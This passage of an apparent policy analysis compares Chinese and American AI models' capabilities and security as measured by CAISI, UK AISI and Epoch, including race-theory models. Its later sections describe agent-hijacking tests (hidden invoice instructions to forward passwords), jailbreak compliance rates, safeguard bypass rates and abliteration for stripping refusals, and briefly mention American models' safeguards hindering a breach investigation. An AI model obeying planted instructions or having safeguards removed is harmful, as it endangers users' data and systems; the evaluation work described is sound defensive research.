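The testers also ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without help. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluation does not estimate the lag in months, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it is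 based only on ExploitBench.

GLM-5.3 followed on August 14. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Some outside evidence supports the company's confidence. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects, behind Anthropic's Fable 5, while GLM-5.2 was fifth.

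*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, so a model half a year behind is still dangerous.

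### Why the estimates differ

UK AISI estimates the lag in cyber at four to seven months. It gave models 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst with no security background and others requiring an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. It then looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar success rate, rather than fitting a trend line. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI found the same match using different tasks, which is a good reason to believe both results.

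On the simulated network, however, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than its place in the headline range suggests. It fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the cyber frontier even then, so V4 was more than seven months behind on this test. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The results also can't show whether a model got stuck because it didn't know how to hack the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan.

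Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability is shorter, at four months. It comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, which compared open-weight and closed models on Epoch's index of overall capability since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

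| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
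| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The measured gap probably depends most on whether developers could see the benchmark questions. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's set, which includes private benchmarks. A developer may have trained on public questions by accident or tuned the model to do well on that kind of question. The LessWrong analysis suggests that both happened to some degree. It also offers a guess that the gap on real work is even larger, because the big closed developers have more business customers and focus less on benchmarks.

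The measured lag can also change by months depending on how models are matched. On the scale that Epoch AI used in May 2026, GPT-5 scored 150.0, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 151.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026. Matching it to GPT-5, the model with the closest score, gives a lag of eight months. Counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher, gives five months. The margins of error for all three models overlap, so neither answer is wrong.

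This is also why Epoch can find an average gap of eight points but a lag of only four months. Epoch compares eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the average pace of about 14 points a year that Epoch has found since late 2024, gaining eight points would take about seven months. American progress comes in jumps, which a trend line smooths out but which still affect a lag counted from one release to another.

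Evaluators with private questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's servers. Instead, they pay another company to run the open model, and a faulty setup there can lower the score without anyone noticing. CAISI downloads the parameters and runs the models on cloud machines it controls, so it doesn't depend on another company's setup.

Developers test models in their own ways. Z.ai explains on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that its ExploitBench score for each flaw combines everything the model achieved across three "revisions". The combined result can't be lower than the best single one. Government scores also vary slightly, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

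Epoch, UK AISI and the LessWrong analysis compare open models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. This difference matters little. When the LessWrong analysis excluded non-Chinese open models, its results for the period since mid-2024 were almost the same.

### Whether the gap is widening

Whether the gap is shrinking or growing depends on the starting date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the gap between open and closed models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. But the LessWrong analysis finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months is also slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. CAISI's chart from May 2026 shows the American lead growing.

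The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared the chart with the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, which instead shows a roughly constant gap between the two countries. Both could be accurate on their own terms. If American models start improving twice as fast and Chinese models stay eight months behind, the lag in months is unchanged but the gap in ability doubles.

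In cyber, by contrast, UK AISI's figures show the lag shrinking. It was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4. UK AISI cautions against extrapolating from this, because in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. The four-to-seven-month figure is based on matches with models released before those jumps.

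In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Lag statistics include a gap like this only once another model has closed it. The lag would have been six months if the first open model to match Mythos Preview had come out in October 2026, and it will be a year if that model comes out in April 2027.

The gap in general ability has probably grown a little since early 2025, while the gap in cyber shrank until about the spring of 2026. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, whereas both governments found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks. This could mean that the gap in cyber has begun to grow again, but Epoch's use of different tests could alone explain its longer figure.

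### Objections to the measurements

The Decoder says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and the release of the center's first DeepSeek evaluation gives reason to think so. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced at the time that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A company that announced an evaluation of its main competitor this way would not expect customers to take the results at face value.

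Still, CAISI has published many findings that don't fit the slogan. It found V4 cheaper than its American counterpart and called GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model anywhere. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a special prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI's method also doesn't seem to lower only Chinese models' scores. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong analysis, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 79% on ARC-AGI-2, while the organization that runs the benchmark gave it 85%.

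The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem than the press release. V4 fell furthest behind on the hacking puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, and DeepSeek had not reported scores for any of them. If the equal-weight rule applies to the nine benchmarks V4 was tested on, these three make up half the total weight. The hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth, as the only tests of cyber skills and abstract reasoning, and PortBench would count for a tenth. An evaluator who merged abstract reasoning into another domain would probably get a shorter lag from the same answers.

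CAISI replies that it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. If true, that rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking. But nothing could really show that five equally weighted domains are the right choice, because the right weights depend on what a person wants to know. A bank worried about hackers, for example, would care about the cyber results and not the mathematics.

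A related weakness of the one-parameter model is that it assumes a single number can describe how good an AI model is at everything. V4 fits that assumption poorly because it is nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in hacking. The eight-month lag is an average over subjects where the lag is much shorter or much longer. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well.

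Outsiders also can't inspect the private tasks, so they wouldn't notice a badly written question or one that happens to favor the way American models work. But publishing the tasks would allow developers to train models on them, which holding them out is meant to prevent.

CAISI's partial answer is to reproduce scores that anyone can check. Its score for V4 on GPQA-Diamond matched the one DeepSeek had reported, and its scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test also matched the reported ones. This shows that the center was running the models properly, since a faulty setup would have lowered those scores too, but it does not show whether the private questions are fair.

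The better defense of CAISI's figure is that other people get similar answers with different questions. The private benchmarks in the LessWrong analysis, several of them run by independent testers, show a gap of eight to ten months, which is, if anything, longer than CAISI's figure. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the first judgments about which data points to accept in that analysis, and OpenAI's access to one of the private benchmarks may have exaggerated the gap. But an online forum and the Commerce Department are unlikely to share a bias.

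### Models that the figure leaves out

For the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. This makes sense for comparing what the two countries can build, but ordinary users would find the American models less helpful with hacking than the scores imply.

All the Chinese models for which CAISI has published a lag are open-weight, but some Chinese companies also sell closed models. Alibaba released a closed model, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, on the same day in April 2026 that Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6. In that month's version of its index, Epoch AI gave the closed model 150.2 and the open one 151.6, which is a tie given the margins of error, so leaving out Alibaba's model made little difference at the time. Leaving out closed models could matter more if Chinese companies begin to keep their best models closed.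 To test those models, CAISI would have to send its private tasks to the developers' servers, and the tasks might not stay private.

Unreleased models are a much larger unknown. The lag is measured between release dates, so it depends on how long each company holds a finished model before releasing it. If American companies test a model for four months before release and Chinese companies test for one, a six-month lag between releases means a nine-month lag between finished models. The gap could also be smaller than the measured lag if a Chinese laboratory or the Chinese military has a strong model that it does not want to release.

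American analysts don't agree on how likely that is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that it is hard to estimate how soon China will have models with the hacking abilities of the newest American ones. It reports that most assessments suggest China either has them already or will have them in slightly less than a year.

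## What a measured gap is worth to a government

Suppose CAISI is right that the best Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones. The United States gains from knowing this only if it changes what somebody does. Decision theorists call that gain the value of information, which is the expected result of the best choice with the information minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

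An invented example shows how to calculate what a measured gap is worth. A government has to decide whether to speed up its cyber defenses, which means taking engineers off other projects to fix old software before Chinese models can attack it. Officials think there is a 40% chance that the gap is short and a 60% chance that it is long. If the gap is short, speeding up scores +10, because the fixes arrive in time. If it is long, speeding up scores −4, because the engineers could have done the same work later at less cost. Waiting is the baseline, so it scores 0 either way.

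Without a test, speeding up has an expected score of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−4) = 1.6. This is better than waiting, so the government speeds up. If it knew the gap for certain, it would speed up only when the gap was short, and the expected score would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Knowing the gap for certain is therefore worth 4 − 1.6 = 2.4.

A test that is right 80% of the time would correctly report a short gap in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases and wrongly report one in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. If the government speeds up whenever the test reports a short gap and waits otherwise, its expected score is 0.32 × 10 + 0.12 × (−4) = 2.72. The test raises the expected score by 1.12, so it is worth having if it costs less than that.

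A test that is right only 60% of the time adds nothing, because the government would speed up whatever the result. Even after the test reported a long gap, there would still be a 31% chance that the gap was short, which is enough to make speeding up the better bet. The 80% test is just as useless to officials who start out 90% sure that the gap is short, because no single result would change their decision.

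Nobody can put a percentage on the accuracy of a real capability test, but the choice of tasks clearly affects the results a lot. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) describes how Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October 2026, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more private questions. On the new version, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world to 12th, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new index is the better measure because it tests whether a model can do long, difficult work. But an official who checked the ranking in September and again in November would have formed two quite different views of the same model.

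Washington was unsure enough about the size of the American lead for a measurement to be useful. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened its report on DeepSeek by putting the lead at about three months, not the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A country with an 18-month lead should probably plan differently from one with a three-month lead. It is less clear that eight months and four months call for different plans, since a water utility that needs two years to replace its software would be late in both cases.

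### Decisions that used the evaluations

The strongest argument for measuring the lag comes from cyber defense. Closed American models usually gain a hacking skill before open-weight models, which anyone can misuse. UK AISI calls this interval "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. It estimates the lag at four to seven months, which is a rough forecast of how long defenders have.

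The forecast has held up fairly well so far. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, at the early end of the forecast's four-to-seven-month range. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger, but CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment of September 17.

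The defenders' head start came from Anthropic's decision, though, not from a government measurement. The company held Mythos Preview back months before UK AISI published its estimate, because it expected the ability to spread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already told organizations to strengthen their defenses, and UK AISI offered its findings as further support for that advice. There is no documented case of an American agency or company changing its defensive plans because of a lag estimate.

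Such an estimate is less useful the later it arrives. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. If defenders have four months, that delay takes up nearly a fifth of their time. UK AISI and CAISI were much faster with Kimi K3. They published their joint assessment on July 23, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the parameters, but had to label the results preliminary.

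The lag is also the wrong measure for some defensive decisions. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A bank in that position needs to know what the attacker's model can do, regardless of whether an American model could do the same thing five months earlier.

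The committee's report, written with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is also the clearest documented use of CAISI's work. It cites NIST's finding about GLM-5.3 while rejecting the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. By the committees' account, GLM-5.3 was comparable to a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six, and the bigger change was in what a model that far behind could do.

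The committees recommend building American open-weight models, finding out where Chinese ones are running, and sharing more information about threats. CAISI's finding supports these proposals, but so do classified briefings, company documents and seven months of investigation. Congress might well have received the same recommendations without CAISI's finding.

On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule on access to advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. Chinese developers had been renting chips there that they could not legally import. BIS (2026) explained the rule as a way to stop people from getting around existing controls. It cited no evaluation of any model, although CAISI is in the same department and one would expect the measurements to matter most in chip policy. The Treasury and the National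 Security Council had written the rule.

Other accounts of the rule do not mention CAISI either. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places it after leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. No documented link exists between CAISI's lag estimates and the rule.

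The gap that matters in the chip debate is in computing power. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in 2027 from six times China's computing power to 12 times. A more transactional policy, which would let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, would reduce the advantage from seven times in 2027 to three or five times by 2030.

A model test could inform that choice but probably wouldn't settle it, because both camps can explain any result. If the measured lag fell to two months, people who want tighter controls would say that too many chips are reaching China, while people who want to sell more chips would say that the controls have failed and are pushing China to do without Nvidia.

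Other government actions also rest on evidence other than model tests. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The summary of their joint advisory describes proxy networks and shared subscriptions, which investigators find by monitoring traffic and accounts rather than testing models. When the White House briefly banned two Anthropic models in June, CAISI's results apparently had little influence.

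Even people who want a lag estimate can often get one elsewhere. In testimony to the House in April 2026, before CAISI had published an estimate, Mahmood used Epoch AI's figure of seven months on average since 2023. CAISI's figure is now useful only for what it adds to Epoch's free one. It could still add a fair amount, because CAISI has private benchmarks and access to models without their usual safeguards.

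The evaluations may soon have a more direct use. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models as they approach the abilities of closed ones. Officials could hardly write such a rule without a way to tell which models it covers.

### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

In the invented example, a test can't make the government worse off, because the government can ignore the result. But in a race, if both competitors learn how close they are, each may change its behavior in ways that hurt both.

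Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked this out for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.
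- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity between teams is written as e. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, a weak team usually can't catch up even if it drops all its precautions.

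Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader picks the safest level that keeps the second team from overtaking, so s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e.

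With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.9, the chance is 10%. The lead, Δ, is roughly what CAISI tries to measure.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other situations, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where nobody knows even that. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

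| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest, because a team that has no idea whether it is strong or weak doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. But governments and their companies already know something about their own models, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. There, knowing the rival's capability raises the danger from 33% to 42% in one row and lowers it from 56% to 42% in another.

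The difference comes from which teams take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. A weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. When both capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the other team is close behind.

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. They consider two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety level. The chance that state 1 wins is

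e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time. If m is 6, the same lead wins about 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, and the model turns back into the 2013 one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a state can greatly improve its odds of winning by sacrificing a little safety. Decisiveness, which they denote m, also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capability. In the case they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. In a race that depends heavily on luck, a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and even close rivals gain little from cutting corners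 on safety.

They also consider the case where the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Both states then become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version seems closer to AI, where a company in second place still releases its model.

A larger gap is not always reassuring, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, the danger grows with the gap, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a larger gap always makes the leader safer. The models therefore give conflicting answers about whether a government should be relieved to learn that a very hostile rival has fallen further behind.

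### How well the models fit the United States and China

These models all estimate the chance of a disaster that harms everyone, not the chance that one country ends up at a disadvantage. A government might reasonably want to know its rival's capability even if the knowledge made the world slightly more dangerous. The race models therefore don't refute the argument for measuring the gap, but they do suggest that measuring it could make a disaster more likely, a possibility the invented example leaves out.

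The models also fit governments poorly because, in them, whoever races also chooses the safety level. In the United States, companies make most of those choices, and several of them race each other as well as China. The "teams" in the 2013 paper look more like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Z.ai than like two governments. In the paper's model, adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public, and these companies can see each other's released AI models. A CAISI report on DeepSeek does little to change the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

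If CAISI published nothing, information about model capabilities would still be mostly public, because Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis test the same released models and developers publish their own scores. The capabilities of unreleased models remain private, and CAISI does not publish those. Its reports make mostly public information somewhat more accurate, which is a much smaller change than moving between two columns of the table.

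Decisiveness is the hardest thing to judge. Nobody can observe m directly in the AI industry, but a current dispute in Washington is close to a disagreement about its value. Rhodium Group describes the dispute as being over what happens once AI models can build their successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of tight export controls think a lead of some months at that point could be decisive. Huang and others expect this capability to be one more step in normal development.

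If Huang's side is right, m is low, and the later model favors openness about capabilities. If Anthropic's side is right, a public finding that China is two months behind could be dangerous, since both countries would see that cutting corners might decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against assuming this too readily, because unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can itself lead states to take needless risks. Their example was media excitement about language models at a time when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That example has aged badly, but the warning about misjudging decisiveness still applies.

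### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, the United States badly overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force, in an episode known as the "missile gap". In October 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

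Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev hoped that a frightening claim would make the United States give up the race. He never proved the claim, so the Americans could not tell how far behind they were and built missiles as fast as they could. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

The later numbers don't fit this reading very well. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so it built the great majority of them after learning that it was ahead by ten to one. Perhaps a program that began in fear had too many contracts and supporters to stop by then, or perhaps fear of falling behind was never the main reason for it. Either way, the correct information did not stop the buildup. An accurate count in 1958 might have been worth far more, because the large decisions had not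 yet been made.

Who does the measuring also matters. The Air Force would operate the American missiles, so it stood to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet force. CAISI is more likely to face pressure to make China look weak, because its parent department promotes American AI. In 2025 the commerce secretary used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to announce American dominance, as NIST reported. However, a future secretary who wanted a bigger budget or tighter controls might prefer that China look strong.

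Chinese developers have the same reason to exaggerate their models' abilities that Khrushchev had to exaggerate his missile force. DeepSeek's V4 looked much closer to the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. Correcting a claim like that is useful, but V4 was easier to inspect than a Soviet missile base, since anyone could download it and run their own tests. CAISI has no way to count unreleased Chinese models, which are a closer equivalent of the hidden missiles.

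Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik to show how public proof of a small gap can instead start a race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the whole world could see that it had succeeded. The United States had underestimated the Soviet program and had not hurried its own. It launched a satellite four months later, and the space race began. The paper has one historical example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. These four examples illustrate the theory but are too few to test it.

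### Publishing results or keeping them secret

Publishing evaluations of Chinese models could also advertise them. A purchasing manager in São Paulo could reasonably read CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2 as a recommendation from the US government.

There is no documented evidence that these reports have won Chinese developers any customers, and companies seem to have found the models without them. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that American firms adopt Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. The committees' investigators reviewed internal evaluation records, so at least some firms were running their own tests.

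A favorable finding can also help people the United States would want to help. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on American frontier models hindered its work.

Suppressing findings favorable to Chinese models would probably do more damage than publishing them. If CAISI published only the tests that Chinese models failed, foreign readers would soon ignore all of them. Its statement that V4 lags by eight months is more believable because CAISI reports on the same page that V4 is cheaper.

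The more serious objection is that a public report can help attackers and competitors. The Kimi K3 assessment reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, days before anyone could download it. A criminal could use that information to choose a model. But the criminal could also find this out within a day by running the model, whereas a hospital's small security team might never test it. CAISI's results also give Chinese developers some help by showing which kinds of tasks their models do badly on, though keeping the tasks themselves private limits this benefit.

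Secret reports can combine test results with intelligence about unreleased models, and can describe an attack in enough detail for another agency to reproduce it. But secrecy makes it easier for results to go unused, as when CAISI's first findings on DeepSeek's R1 stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The government in the invented example reads the test results and fixes the software itself, but in reality private companies run most of the banks, power stations and software that need fixing, and few of their engineers are allowed to read a classified report.

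Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also interfere with building trust, which makes agreements between competitors harder to reach.

Officials can publish some findings and restrict others. The House committees attached a classified annex to their public report, and NSA, CISA and FBI marked their advisory on distillation for unrestricted sharing. CAISI could similarly publish a dangerous open-weight model's general capability level and the weakness of its safeguards immediately. It could share the working attacks only with the companies whose software they exploit until those companies have fixed the flaws.

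## Security tests, customers and technical standards

A capability score shows what an attacker could do with a Chinese model. A hospital that wants to run its appointment system on that model also has to consider the risks to itself. Even a very good product from a rival can put its users at a disadvantage, because the rival might read their data, cut off their access, slant the answers or hide a function in the software.

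If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it avoids the first two dangers, but it still depends on whatever the developer trained into the model. CAISI therefore tests how easily an outsider can turn a model against its user, how readily the model helps with harmful requests, and how often it repeats Chinese government positions.

### Agent hijacking

An AI agent is a model that can act, for instance by reading email, opening files and sending replies. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads, and doesn't have to break into a company's network to do it. A fake invoice might contain a line telling the agent to forward the company's passwords, and a weak model would treat that line as an order from its owner.

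CAISI tests for this in a simulated office, where the agent uses tools to handle invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide an attack in this material and record whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, in part or in full.

In September 2025, CAISI reported results for three DeepSeek models. Agents running on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in the same evaluation, the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

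GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of the attacks CAISI selected hijacked it. CAISI collected 31 publicly available attacks and picked the one that worked best against each model, for each of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. It chose the attacks using one set of scenarios and tested them on another, as a real attacker would practice beforehand.

A perfect score against known attacks may only mean that the developer trained the model to resist those attacks. NIST saw something similar with an American model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It resisted old attacks far better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded much more often when testers wrote new ones specifically for it.

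For this reason, CAISI also uses a program that repeatedly generates new attacks against a specific model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test used one malicious task hidden in one place, with five runs per model, so it is weak evidence for a ranking. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

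Falling behind in security may also expose a country's models to attacks developed against its rival's. When NIST analyzed a large competition in hijacking AI agents, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. A method of hijacking the most robust American model would therefore probably work on a less robust Chinese model too.

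### Jailbreaks and removable safeguards

CAISI's jailbreak results of September 2025 showed an even wider gap. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests for hacking help in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed. But the model never refused during ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on browser software, over as many as 300 messages each. Security researchers do the same work legitimately, and the tasks did not mention any criminal purpose, so a criminal could apparently get help by leaving out the reason for asking.

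GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI's evaluation added information on safeguards and hijacking, on which Z.ai had published no results.

The American models ran with their developers' outer filters switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any. This fairly compares what customers get when they download GLM-5.2, which comes without filters, though a company that hosts the model could add its own. It is less fair as a comparison of how carefully the developers trained their models.

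Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Training makes a model refuse certain requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again. They can retrain the model to comply, or use a method called abliteration, which identifies the internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it, leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. Companies run a closed model's filters as separate programs on their own servers, but a person running an open-weight model can leave such filters out.

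CAISI therefore calls its safeguard scores a "lower bound" on misuse. They measure how much harmful help people can get through the wording of their requests alone. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests in the test, someone with no technical skill might get answers to about that share, but a group that has removed the safeguards might get nearly any answer the model can produce. A good score means some protection against casual misuse but very little against determined attackers. The same applies to American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so this danger comes from publishing the parameters, regardless of the developer's country.

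Hijacking is different because the attacker doesn't control the victim's copy of the model. A customer such as a hospital wants its defenses to work and can add filters, so a careful customer may be safer than the score suggests. But if the model is open-weight, an attacker can download an identical copy and practice on it for weeks without anyone noticing.

The two kinds of test also matter for different decisions. Hijacking results can help a hospital choose a model. Jailbreak results are less useful to the hospital, and criminals could still use GLM-5.2 even if every American buyer refused it.

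### Political answers

To measure censorship, CAISI asks models about Chinese history and politics and checks how often their answers agree with the Communist Party's talking points. The 2025 test had 190 questions, according to iHLS, a security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims as the American ones. The gap looks smaller in absolute terms, since Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

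Language made a larger difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores come from a larger set of questions, so they cannot be compared with DeepSeek's from September. A company that tested the model only in English might see little wrong with it and then offer it to customers who write in Chinese.

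Other testers have also found censorship. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap, which rated R1-0528 the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released by then. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes asking DeepSeek about a Chinese ambassador's remark in a 2023 interview that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. In Chinese and English, DeepSeek avoided the subject and often said it could not answer, while Western systems summarized the interview in detail.

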